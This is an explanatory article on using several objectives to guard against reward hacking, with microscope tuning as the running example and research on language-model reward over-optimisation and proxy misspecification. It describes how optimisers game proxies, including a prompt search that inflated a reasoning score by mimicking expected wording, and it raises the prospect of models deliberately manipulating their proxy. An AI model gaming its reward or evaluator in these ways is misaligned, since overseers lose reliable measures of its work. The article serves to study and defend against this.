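# Multi-objective reward design as a guard against reward hacking in automated optimisation

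## How optimising one number goes wrong, and what several objectives change

A program controls an electron microscope with the sole objective of maximising image contrast. It settles on a blurred, bright image that has higher contrast than every sharp one but shows almost nothing of the sample.

Multi-objective reward design is a common guard against results like this. The people running the search score each solution on several objectives instead of one, and keep only the solutions that strike some balance between them. Researchers use it on microscopes and particle accelerators and in training language models, and the same few terms describe all of these cases.

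An *optimisation loop* is a system that repeatedly proposes a setting or a behaviour, scores it, and uses the score to choose the next one. The *true objective* is the goal people care about and finally judge the result by. The loop cannot measure it directly, so it uses a *proxy metric*, here contrast, as a measurable stand-in. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy metric while the true objective gets worse. The blurred picture is also a *degenerate extreme*, a solution that is best on one metric and useless for the purpose.

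Kalinin, Liu and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Human-in-the-loop*, an opinion piece on machine learning in electron microscopy, between the "objective" of an experiment and its "reward". A reward is something the instrument can quantify at once, such as resolution or low beam damage. The objective might be a more stable material for solar cells, and researchers learn how much one microscope session contributed to it only much later, after more experiments and some theory. Bayesian optimisation, a search method that suits microscope tuning, needs a score at every step because it fits a statistical model to past measurements, uses the model to pick the next setting, measures there and refits. A proxy is therefore hard to avoid, even in a careful laboratory. Kalinin and colleagues name reward hacking as a potential problem for such experiments, but give no figures on how often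 it happens.

### Hackable and unhackable proxies

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Their setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *policy* is the program's rule for choosing actions, and the value J(π) of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less. Take a proxy reward with value J₁ and a true reward with value J₂. The pair is *hackable* if the available policies include some π and π′ such that

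J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some change of policy from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and improving the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen can cancel out one of the rewarded rooms but never outweigh it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (true worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (true worth 2). Rounding off the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable,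 because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (true worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true worth 3).

Most sets of policies that matter have no interesting unhackable proxies, though these toy cases might suggest otherwise. A reward function is *trivial* if every policy gets the same value under it, and two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank the policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that on any set of policies containing an open subset, two non-trivial reward functions are either equivalent or hackable. An open subset is a region with some volume, where one can nudge the probability of any action slightly up or down and stay inside. Both the set of all policies and the set of all policies within some small margin of the best score contain an open subset, so looking only at good policies does not help.

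This is because a policy's value is linear in how often it visits each combination of state and action. The value is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that combination. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which value rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some step raises value under one and lowers it under the other, and a set of visit counts with volume always has room for that step. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem as a special case of a broader result, which doesn't require linearity and covers errors in a program's model of its environment as well as errors in its reward.

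The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, every state reachable, and a reward that depends on the present situation rather than on the history. It assumes nothing about how the environment responds to actions. Its most important assumption is that the policy set has volume. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, a non-trivial proxy exists that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.) This result covers a microscope with a finite menu of settings, if each setting is treated as a policy. However, it guarantees only that some unhackable proxy exists and gives no reason to think that contrast is the one.

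Nearly every proxy is hackable under the definition given by Skalse and colleagues, but many cause no trouble in practice. They concede that the definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable if it reverses the true ranking of any two policies, even policies no search would find. A program learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so the existence of a policy with a poor dishwashing score and enormous true value does no harm. They also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built proxy rewards by hand for a range of simulated tasks and saw hacking in five of nine settings.

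*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a rival definition that ties hacking to actual harm. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields a policy with less true reward than the base policy. A loop that improves an image and then loses half of the improvement has not hacked anything by this standard, although the second stretch, where the image gets worse, is a hack by the plainer definition. Someone tuning an instrument will care about that stretch under either definition, because the loop had found a better setting and left it.

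### Why stronger search widens the gap

People pick a proxy because it tracks the goal over the solutions they have seen. At ordinary microscope settings, better focus increases both contrast and visible detail, so an operator has good reason to trust contrast. But at other settings, turning the detector's gain far up can produce contrast even when the beam is defocused.

Suppose one setting in a thousand is of this kind, and each of these outscores all the rest. A search that tries ten settings at random and keeps the best has about a 1% chance of ending on a bad one. With 1,000 tries the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The three searches differ only in the number of tries; the proxy and its average agreement with the goal are the same. A loop that learns from its scores may well need fewer tries, because after one high score it proposes more settings from the same region.

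Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two effects that this story runs together. One is plain noise. Let the proxy score equal the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed with mean zero. Picking high scorers picks partly for quality and partly for luck, and the expected true quality of a solution that scores s is

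s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If worth and noise have equal variances, a solution that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 10 is worth 5. The gap between score and worth grows from 2 to 5, but worth also rises. This kind of noise makes the score an overestimate, but it doesn't make further search harmful.

True quality falls only when its relation to the proxy breaks, which tends to happen when the search moves outside the range of cases used to build the proxy. Gao and colleagues gave the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the data, a model trained on that data may reward length itself, and a search for high scores will then produce answers so long that the extra length adds nothing. They attributed most of the decline in their experiments to this effect. They set aside the possibility that the system under training deliberately manipulates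 its proxy, because they judged the models of 2022 too weak to do so, and they warned that their findings might not hold for stronger models.

Some errors in a proxy are harmless under any amount of search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is too high by the same constant everywhere, which still ranks every solution correctly. The same work cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others, in which optimising an imperfect proxy can lead to steady improvement, the familiar rise and fall, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement. Errors do harm when they favour the solutions that the search goes on to find. A report by Wahi, also cited there, describes such errors in a search over prompts for a language model. One altered prompt raised a score for the quality of the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the expected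 wording, but the model's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not improve.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Researchers had seen this pattern many times before 2022 but had rarely measured it, because the true objective in language-model work is human judgement, which is expensive to collect. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a language model with an added output that scores answers) in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained and tested smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

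They used two kinds of search. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score; reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the answers. They tracked the amount of optimisation by a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

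R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed R(d) = d(α − β log d). Here α sets the early gain and β the damage. In the best-of-n formula, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps climbing. They had fitted the best-of-n curve on searches of up to 1,000 answers when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000, and the prediction held up. Larger proxies had smaller β. A penalty on distance, a popular safeguard, did no more for the gold score than stopping early would have done.

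*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve from that earlier work on reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the gold score.

The 2022 experiments left unclear how much further one can safely search with a better-informed proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer, and it is not encouraging. The best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

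√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the search budget, again measured as KL divergence. While K is the smaller term, more search pays. Once K has outgrown log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support any further gain, and extra search brings only the risk of decline. The safe budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, by about the same fixed amount for each doubling.

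Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, the peak true reward tracked √log M with an R² of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit). This is only weak evidence for √log M over plain log M, which fitted the same data with an R² of 0.990 and did slightly better for that proxy once the labels were noisy. Growth is very slow under either formula. √log M rises by a factor of about 1.4 across a 500-fold increase in comparisons. They tested the law by choosing among sampled answers and by reweighting them, but have not yet tested it by training a policy or with human labels.

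A more accurate proxy does not always hold up better under optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These models beat those that give only a score on validation tests, but their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy is optimised against them. A laboratory that checks its proxy on a fixed set of examples is testing it on ordinary solutions, where the proxy was likely to agree with the goal anyway.

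These measurements come from language models, mostly with another model replacing the human judges, and there is no reason to expect the constants to carry over to a microscope. The general pattern probably does carry over, because its mechanism requires only a search that optimises a proxy and some region where the proxy diverges from the goal.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

If improving the one score brings such slow gains, the alternative is to add a second score. For the microscope, a natural candidate is lattice visibility, which is how clearly the regular rows of atoms stand out in the image. The table gives invented scores for four settings, and higher is better in both columns.

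| Setting | Contrast | Lattice visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One solution *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Setting 2 dominates setting 4, with 0.55 against 0.40 on contrast and 0.50 against 0.40 on lattice visibility. No setting dominates setting 1, which has the highest contrast, or setting 3, which has the highest lattice visibility. Setting 2 is also undominated, because it beats setting 1 on lattice visibility and setting 3 on contrast. The *Pareto front* is the set of solutions that no other available solution dominates, which here is settings 1, 2 and 3.

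Setting 1, which gives the blurred, bright picture, is on the Pareto front. Sorting by dominance removed a mediocre compromise but kept this degenerate extreme, along with a second extreme, setting 3, which the new metric added. Dominance is working as defined, because it removes a setting only if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Setting 1's large advantage on one metric keeps it on the front. A person, or a rule for combining the scores, still has to choose a setting from the front.

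Even discarding a dominated setting assumes that the true objective never falls when both scores rise. If setting 4 used a much gentler beam and the sample were fragile, it might be the best of the four, but a Pareto front based on contrast and lattice visibility would have removed it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models trained on several rewards, makes the general point that Pareto optimality among the measured rewards "is not sufficient" when results are judged by a true reward that the training cannot observe.

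The theorem about hackable pairs holds for any two reward functions, even if neither is the true one, so it also applies to two proxies. If two proxy metrics are non-trivial and not equivalent, then on any set of policies with volume, some change of policy raises the first metric and lowers the second. The theorem does not establish whether the hack is among those changes.

A weighted sum of two rewards is itself a reward, so it is also hackable against the true objective on a set of policies with volume, unless it happens to rank every policy correctly. Adding objectives can change where the score and the goal diverge, and can make those places harder for a search to reach, but it cannot be expected to eliminate them. For example, when *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a correction for answer length to the training objective, over-optimisation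 did not decrease and may have worsened.

So the modest claim to test is that a second objective discourages hacking the first. In the table, moving from setting 2 to setting 1 raises contrast by 0.45 but lowers lattice visibility by 0.40, and a loop that measured only contrast would have registered only the gain. The claim fails if the blurred picture also scores well on lattice visibility, or if the final selection rule gives more weight to the 0.45 gain than to the 0.40 loss.

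## Choosing objectives that catch each other's failures

A second objective protects a search only against failures that lower that objective's score. Lattice visibility penalises a bright but blurred image, because blurring hides the rows of atoms, but it doesn't penalise a beam that produces a crisp image while destroying the sample. It therefore makes sense to identify the possible failures first, then choose objectives whose scores they would lower.

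### Listing the failures first

The designer lists every known way to raise each metric without serving the goal, then adds objectives until each of those ways lowers the score on at least one objective. The table shows this for the electron microscope, with invented entries. Each row is a move from a good setting to a useless or harmful one, and higher scores are better in all three columns.

| Failure | Contrast | Lattice visibility | Gentleness of the beam |
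|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the beam and turning up the detector's gain | rises | falls | no change |
| Moving to a speck of dirt with sharp edges | rises | falls | no change |
| Using a very strong beam that damages the sample | rises | rises | falls |
| Letting electrical interference print regular stripes on the image | rises | rises | no change |

If a search scores only contrast, all four failures raise the score. Adding lattice visibility penalises the blur and the dirt, and adding gentleness penalises the strong beam. The stripes still go unpenalised, because software that detects regular rows can misidentify them as rows of atoms. One fix is to add a fourth objective, the agreement between two scans of the same area, since stripes from interference usually appear in a different place in the second scan.

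That fourth objective can also be gamed, so it needs its own rows. For example, two empty grey images agree almost perfectly. Contrast and lattice visibility both fall for such images, so the existing objectives already penalise this failure, and the list needs no additions until someone thinks of another failure.

If a row has no "falls" in it, the bad setting dominates the good one, and a search that keeps only the Pareto front will discard the good image. A single "falls" prevents this, although the bad image may stay on the front alongside the good one.

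Some of the failures that are easiest to miss come from the instrument itself. Kalinin (2026), in *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, points out that detector gain, background subtraction, exposure time and beam current all change a spectrometer's reading for the same material. A loop that controls any of these may be able to raise its score without finding anything new in the sample. Kalinin wants the controller to have the calibration state, the processing steps and the raw spectrum along with each reward.

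Objectives that reward a method instead of a result also create new failures. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving programs by reinforcement learning. They judged that 13 rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They advise measuring outcomes and making exceptions only for good reasons, such as adding hints in a way that provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

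Even a small reward for a useful intermediate step can lead a program to stay at that step instead of pursuing its final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a program with a terminal goal, which gives a large reward M, and an instrumental goal, which is a step on the way there. After each visit to the terminal goal, the program spends a very long time in an ordinary state. If this wait lasts 1,000 steps, going for the terminal goal earns about M/1,000 per step. If the proxy also gives M/20 for every step at the instrumental goal, a program that stays there forever earns about fifty times as much.

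Kalinin avoids this mistake in a simulated microscope whose controller decides when to take an image and when to take a spectrum. Images help the controller choose and interpret later spectra, but they earn no immediate reward. A controller rewarded for each image might fill the session with images.

No first list of objectives is complete, and designers naturally respond to a new failure by adding a penalty for it. Knox and colleagues consider this a warning sign, because tuning a reward until the trained program behaves better can have unexamined consequences. They would use observed behaviour to measure outcomes better, or to adjust hints that designers keep separate from the true reward. For the stripes, this would mean first repairing the lattice score, perhaps by checking the row spacing against the known crystal, and adding a fourth objective only if that fails.

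### What happens to whatever the list leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much harm an incomplete list of objectives does when attributes compete for limited resources. A state of the world s consists of L attributes that people care about, s₁ to s_L, and people's utility U(s) increases with each one. Possible states must satisfy a constraint C(s) ≤ 0. C also increases with each attribute, so once the resources run out, one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. No attribute sᵢ can fall below its minimum bᵢ.

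The optimiser has no access to U. It improves a proxy as far as the constraint allows, and this proxy depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L.

Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. Lowering it a little would free some resources, and using these on an attribute in the proxy would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

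The same argument applies to a Pareto front. Trading away a missing attribute raises one named objective and lowers none of the others, so the new state dominates the old one. Every state on the front of the named objectives therefore has every missing attribute at its minimum. Keeping the scores separate instead of adding them up doesn't protect an attribute that has no score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A designer who includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, because they are easier to measure, ends up with about 7.1 of each and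 none of the other two. Compared with the best state, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while true utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

Including more attributes in the objective helps in this example. True utility ends at 10 when the system optimises revenue alone, 17.3 when it optimises revenue, engagement and diversity, and 20 when it optimises all four attributes. But these modest losses depend on the floor at zero. If well-being could fall much further, and each fall freed more resources for revenue, the optimiser would keep reducing it.

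The second theorem covers this case. For any level of utility u, however low, full optimisation of the proxy takes true utility down to u or below if even one missing attribute has a low enough floor. Including three of four attributes in the proxy is then no safer in the end than including one, although the decline may come later.

The theorem mainly requires that, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Roughly, moving too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or has utility below u. Diminishing returns and costs that don't shrink towards zero are usually enough to guarantee this. The condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy that an optimiser can push to its limit while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

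Parts of this model fit a microscope well. A higher beam dose gives more signal but damages the sample, so image quality and an intact sample do compete. A search can destroy a sample only once, which limits the loss, but losing one sample may make a session worthless. However, the theorems describe optimisation carried to its end, and a real session stops after some number of measurements. In the simulated recommender, true utility rose at first, then levelled off and fell, so a short search with an incomplete list of objectives may do no harm.

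The model also assumes that the proxy measures its named attributes correctly, so the only possible fault is leaving an attribute out. A real proxy can also measure an attribute wrongly, as when a contrast score responds to detector gain, so its list can include everything that matters and still fail.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups this work with proposals to limit how hard a system optimises. One remedy in the original paper limits side effects more than effort, by forbidding the optimiser to change any attribute that the proxy leaves out. If the proxy also values the attributes it includes the way people do when everything else stays fixed, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is difficult to apply because someone has to hold a large set of attributes steady without knowing what all of them are.

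Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let a person revise the proxy at regular intervals. Revision alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because an optimiser might severely reduce an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain in a named one, and the safest choice against such an optimiser is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume that the optimiser wastes nothing and lowers a missing attribute only to raise a named one. The person names the J attributes on which a little more resource would currently do the most good, lets the optimiser run a short distance, and then chooses again. They prove that every short enough run improves true utility, until a little more resource would do equal good on each of the top J + 1 attributes.

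Combining the two remedies works best in theory. If the person names the attributes where extra resource does the most and the least good, and the optimiser holds all others fixed, repeated runs converge on the best possible state. This guarantee requires both sets of assumptions to hold, and according to the paper, each is hard to meet in practice.

A laboratory can approximate the remedies by revising its objectives between runs and setting fixed limits on anything valuable that no objective measures.

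### Three rewards for a tapping probe

In *The Power of the Pareto Front*, Liu and Kalinin (2025) used both objectives and a fixed limit with a scanning probe microscope, which scans a surface with a sharp tip on the end of a tiny flexible beam. In tapping mode, the beam vibrates and the tip briefly touches the surface in each cycle. A bump reduces the vibration, and a feedback circuit raises the tip until the vibration returns to its target size. The height map is the record of these corrections.

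The search adjusted the drive amplitude (how hard the instrument shakes the beam), the setpoint (the target size of the vibration) and the integral gain (how strongly the feedback reacts to an error). Operators normally tune these settings by intuition and experience, but Liu and Kalinin replaced that judgement with three rewards.

Agreement between scan lines is the most intuitive of the objectives. The tip crosses each line of the sample forwards and then backwards, and a probe that follows the surface properly should record the same heights both times. A search that maximised agreement alone would tend to bring the probe closer to the surface and tap harder, since firm contact makes the surface easier to follow. It might also find the easier solution of losing the surface completely, because the probe can then record two flat lines that match.

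The next objective rewards keeping the tip close to the sample. It penalises a probe that has drifted away, but a search that maximised only closeness could keep pressing the tip down, at the risk of blunting it or damaging the sample.

The remaining reward uses the phase, the lag between the driving force and the tip's vibration. The phase indicates whether the net force on the tip is attractive, as in gentle contact, or repulsive, as in harder contact. The reward increases with the share of the image's pixels where the force is attractive. It is easy to maximise by lifting the probe, but the probe then follows the surface badly.

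Maximising any one reward alone leads to a degenerate result in which at least one of the others falls. Pressing the probe too hard lowers the phase reward, and lifting it lowers the closeness reward and usually the agreement reward. Liu and Kalinin observed both tendencies when they changed the weight on agreement, which made the probe press closer or pull back.

None of the three rewards measures damage directly. Before the search began, Liu and Kalinin recorded force-distance curves, which show how the probe responds as it approaches the surface, and used them to set a safety limit that the search could not cross for any score. A limit suits damage better than a fourth reward would, because the search trades rewards against each other, and no improvement in one image is worth a ruined tip. The limit also matters early in the search, when the program picks settings at random and has no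 scores to guide it.

The run started with 10 random measurements, followed by 50 that the program chose using multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, which fits a separate statistical model to each reward. There were 100 × 100 × 50 possible combinations of settings, so the 60 measurements covered about one in 8,000. Liu and Kalinin used a calibration grating (a standard sample with a known pattern) and water droplets on mica. They also tested the method on crystals of a caesium bismuth iodide, including one with a deep hole, and reported good scans.

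### Testing the objectives themselves

A run like this produces 60 sets of scores, and plotting one reward against another shows how much each contributes. On the droplets, Liu and Kalinin used these scatter plots to compare two ways of scoring agreement between scan lines. One measured the difference in height between the forward and backward lines, and the other measured their correlation, or how closely they rise and fall together.

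The correlation reward stayed at or near −1, the limit set by a floor under the logarithm's argument in the formula, so it had little influence on the search. A plausible reason is that two passes over the same droplets correlate strongly even when the tracking is mediocre, because correlation ignores any constant offset between the lines. The height difference improved much more over the run and changed more smoothly. Liu and Kalinin preferred it because it separates good scans from bad ones more clearly.

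The phase reward had a different weakness. On the calibration grating, it depended on only about 3% of the pixels. In a 256-pixel scan line that would be about eight pixels, few enough for a little noise to change the score. It distinguished settings better on the droplets, so a laboratory that checks its objectives on a standard grating could draw the wrong conclusion about its real samples. The phase reward also saturates once all the pixels are in the gentle regime, so its score barely changes as the settings get gentler.

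These findings suggest a few checks a laboratory can make before trusting a set of objectives. The easiest is to see whether each objective varies at all over the settings the search can reach. The 10 random measurements are enough for a first look, before the program takes the other 50. An objective that barely changes cannot penalise settings that exploit another objective. The exception is a score that stays flat over ordinary settings but drops sharply when something goes badly wrong. The correlation score might behave this way if the feedback became unstable and the two lines stopped resembling each other. Such a score is probably more useful as a fixed limit than as something to maximise.

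An objective should also conflict with the others to some degree. Liu and Kalinin show why with artificial rewards on a grid of two settings. When they plot a reward against itself, the same combination of settings is best on both axes and the Pareto front shrinks to one point, so the second score doesn't change the choice. When they plot a reward against its opposite, any gain on one score is a loss on the other, so every combination is on the front and sorting by dominance removes nothing. A useful pair is between these extremes. For example, pairing a reward with a copy rotated by a quarter turn gives a front that has trade-offs but still rules out most combinations.

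Ordinary measurements may not reveal a conflict between objectives. For example, someone who compared contrast and lattice visibility only while improving the focus would think one of them redundant. A more direct check is to produce the failure deliberately, score it on every objective, and compare the scores with those of a good image. These measurements replace the guesses in one row of the failure table.

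People's judgements offer a similar test of the list. One of the eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose is that when people agree one outcome is better than another, the reward should rank it higher. For a set of objectives, this means that an image operators agree is worse should never dominate a better one. If it does, either some score is wrong or the list is missing something the operators can see.

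It is less clear what to do about overlap. Knox and colleagues warn against two parts of a reward that measure the same outcome, and recommend removing the duplication. For example, height difference and correlation both measure how well the two scan lines agree, so adding them together would count agreement twice. But if the aim is to catch hacks, two measurements of the same outcome can be worth having when they fail in different ways. A second detector with its own gain setting also measures contrast, but turning up the first detector's gain would not change its reading. The usefulness of an objective depends on whether it adds information about some failure on the list, not on whether its name suggests a repeat.

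This evidence is about how rewards are defined. Liu and Kalinin did not measure how often a search on one reward, or on all three, ended in a useless scan, so their study gives no rate of reward hacking for either. It does show that a laboratory can define three objectives that function as fewer, and that 60 measurements are enough to detect this.

Comparing the scores with each other also can't show that they represent the goal. That requires a reference outside the loop. Kalinin built one by simulating experiments on spectra recorded in an earlier study. The controller received only the spectra it had used part of its budget to measure, while a separate evaluator had the complete map. One reward, a fall in the model's uncertainty, turned out to be an imperfect proxy for a fall in its actual error. A model's assessment of itself is also unreliable while it has little data, so Kalinin multiplied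 the model-based rewards by N/(N + N₀), where N is the number of spectra so far and N₀ is the number at which the weight reaches one half.

The evaluator's results also depended on the experiment's aim. Finding the strongest response in the sample and learning how response depends on structure across the whole sample favoured different models and different ways of choosing measurements. Deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a statistical model, often found the strongest response. Among the controllers that had learned their own strategy, those using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, made the smallest prediction errors when Kalinin compared them on the same inputs. Experimenters cannot determine which aim they have by checking the individual scores, and each aim has a different list of failures.

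## Combining the scores into a decision rule

Once a laboratory has chosen its objectives, each setting has several scores, and the laboratory needs a way to decide which setting is better. *Scalarisation* combines the scores into a single number. Other rules rank the settings without computing such a number, and a laboratory can also postpone the decision by keeping the whole Pareto front. The choice of rule matters a lot because, with the same four microscope settings, some common rules lead to the useful compromise and others to the blurred picture.

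### Six rules applied to four settings

Setting 1, the blurred picture, scored 1.00 for contrast (c) and 0.10 for lattice visibility (v). Setting 2, the compromise, scored 0.55 for contrast and 0.50 for visibility. Setting 3 scored 0.10 and 1.00, and setting 4 scored 0.40 on both.

| Rule | Formula | Setting chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | highest w·c + (1 − w)·v | 1 or 3, never 2 |
| Weighted product | highest cᵃ × vᵇ | 2 if a = b |
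| Minimum | highest min(c, v) | 2 |
| Threshold | highest c among settings with v ≥ t | 2 if t is above 0.10 and at most 0.50 |
| Strict priority | highest c, with v only to break ties | 1 |
| No combination | every undominated setting | 1, 2 and 3 |

The weighted sum is the most familiar rule. With equal weights, settings 1 and 3 both score 0.55 and setting 2 scores 0.525. No choice of weights ranks setting 2 first, because setting 1 beats it whenever w, the weight on contrast, is above about 0.47, and setting 3 beats it whenever w is below about 0.53.

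The product with equal exponents gives 0.275 for setting 2 and 0.10 for each extreme, because one very low score makes the whole product low. Unequal exponents can reverse this ranking. If the laboratory squares contrast before multiplying, setting 2 still scores higher than setting 1 (0.151 against 0.10), but if it cubes contrast, setting 1 scores higher (0.10 against 0.083).

The minimum rates each setting by its lowest score, which is 0.50 for setting 2 and 0.10 for the extreme settings. Because it ignores any higher score, a setting that scored 0.90 and 0.50 would tie with setting 2, though it is plainly better.

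A threshold is useful only if the laboratory knows what value to choose. If the minimum lattice visibility is 0.05, setting 1 passes and is chosen because it has the highest contrast, but a minimum of 0.60 leaves only setting 3. Liu and Kalinin's safety limit for the tapping probe was also a threshold, and they could use force-distance curves to set it. Nothing comparable exists for lattice visibility, so the 0.30 minimum is a guess.

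Strict priority, also called lexicographic order, ranks settings by the first score and uses the second only to break exact ties. Putting contrast first selects setting 1, and putting lattice visibility first selects setting 3. Measured scores almost never tie exactly, so in practice this rule optimises only the first score.

Keeping the Pareto front, which holds many trade-offs at once, lets people see the available trade-offs before choosing one. Roussel, Hanuka and Edelen (2021), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Online Accelerator Tuning*, note that a weighted sum yields a solution for one set of weights, and that operators who want a different trade-off have to repeat the search from scratch.

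### Why a weighted sum misses the compromise

The reason is easiest to see on a graph with contrast on one axis and lattice visibility on the other. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Maximising the sum means moving the line outwards as far as possible while it still touches an available setting.

Settings 1 and 3 both lie on the line c + v = 1.10. The scores of setting 2 add up to 1.05, so it sits just inside that line, in a concave region of the front. Whatever the weights, setting 1 or setting 3 has a higher weighted sum than setting 2. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave region. A slightly better compromise, scoring 0.60 and 0.55, would lie outside the line, and equal weights would choose it. Whether a weighted sum can find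 the compromise therefore depends on the shape of the front, which the laboratory doesn't know before it searches.

The midpoint of the line between settings 1 and 3 represents a batch with half its images taken at each setting. Its average scores are 0.55 and 0.55, which match setting 2 on contrast and beat it on lattice visibility, even though no image in the batch is good on both. A rule that uses only averages can't distinguish this batch from one whose images are real compromises. If the goal requires both properties in the same image, the laboratory has to combine the scores for each image, using a rule that penalises imbalance, before it takes any average.

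Under the product rule, points with the same product form a curve that bends towards the corner where both scores are zero, so the rule can select points in a dent, but only to a limited depth. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the product rule is a weighted sum on logarithmic axes and misses points that lie in a dent on those axes. Suppose the only compromise available scored 0.30 on both metrics. Neither extreme dominates it, but its product is 0.09, which is less than the extremes' 0.10, and no other choice of exponents would make the rule select it.

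Ranking the settings by their lowest score would select that compromise, by 0.30 to 0.10. The minimum's lines of equal score are right-angled corners, so they can touch the front even where it is dented inwards. If the laboratory first multiplies each score by a suitable factor, the minimum can select any point on the front, including setting 1, so a badly chosen factor will still produce the blurred picture.

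### What each rule assumes about the scales

A weighted sum trades one score against the other at a fixed rate. A loss of 0.1 in lattice visibility lowers the total by the same amount whether the image starts at 0.9 or at 0.1, and a large enough gain in contrast can offset any loss. The result also depends on the units. If the software reports contrast from 0 to 100 and lattice visibility from 0 to 1, maximising an unweighted sum is close to maximising contrast alone. Adding a constant to either score doesn't change how the images rank.

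The product has the opposite sensitivities. Changing the units of a score multiplies every product by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone, but moving the zero point can reverse it. If the laboratory adds 10 to every score in the example, setting 1 gets 11 × 10.1 = 111.1 and setting 2 gets 10.55 × 10.5 = 110.8, so setting 1, the blurred picture, ranks first. The product therefore needs scores where zero means none of the quality being measured. It also fails with negative scores, because two bad scores can multiply to a high positive number.

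Taking the minimum makes sense only if equal numbers on the two scores are equally bad. If contrast ran from 0 to 10 while lattice visibility still ran from 0 to 1, setting 3 would score 1.0 on both and win. Using a threshold requires a meaningful cutoff on the restricted score but only a ranking on the other. Strict priority and the Pareto front use only rankings, so stretching a scale doesn't affect them.

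A designer can also use the scales deliberately. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) deals with search agents, language models that look up documents before they answer. Their reward is the score of the final answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents, and both scores run from 0 to 1. The progress bonus is at most 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks one that scores zero. The bonus helps separate attempts whose answers are about equally good.

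This bound prevents only large reversals. An answer that scores 0.6 with the full bonus totals 0.85, which beats an answer that scores 0.8 with no bonus. Before training, the researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved attempts and compared how often the bonus reversed the order of two attempts, without looking at evaluation scores. This check takes little effort, and a microscope laboratory could run it on its first ten random measurements.

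### Five formulas for one electron beam

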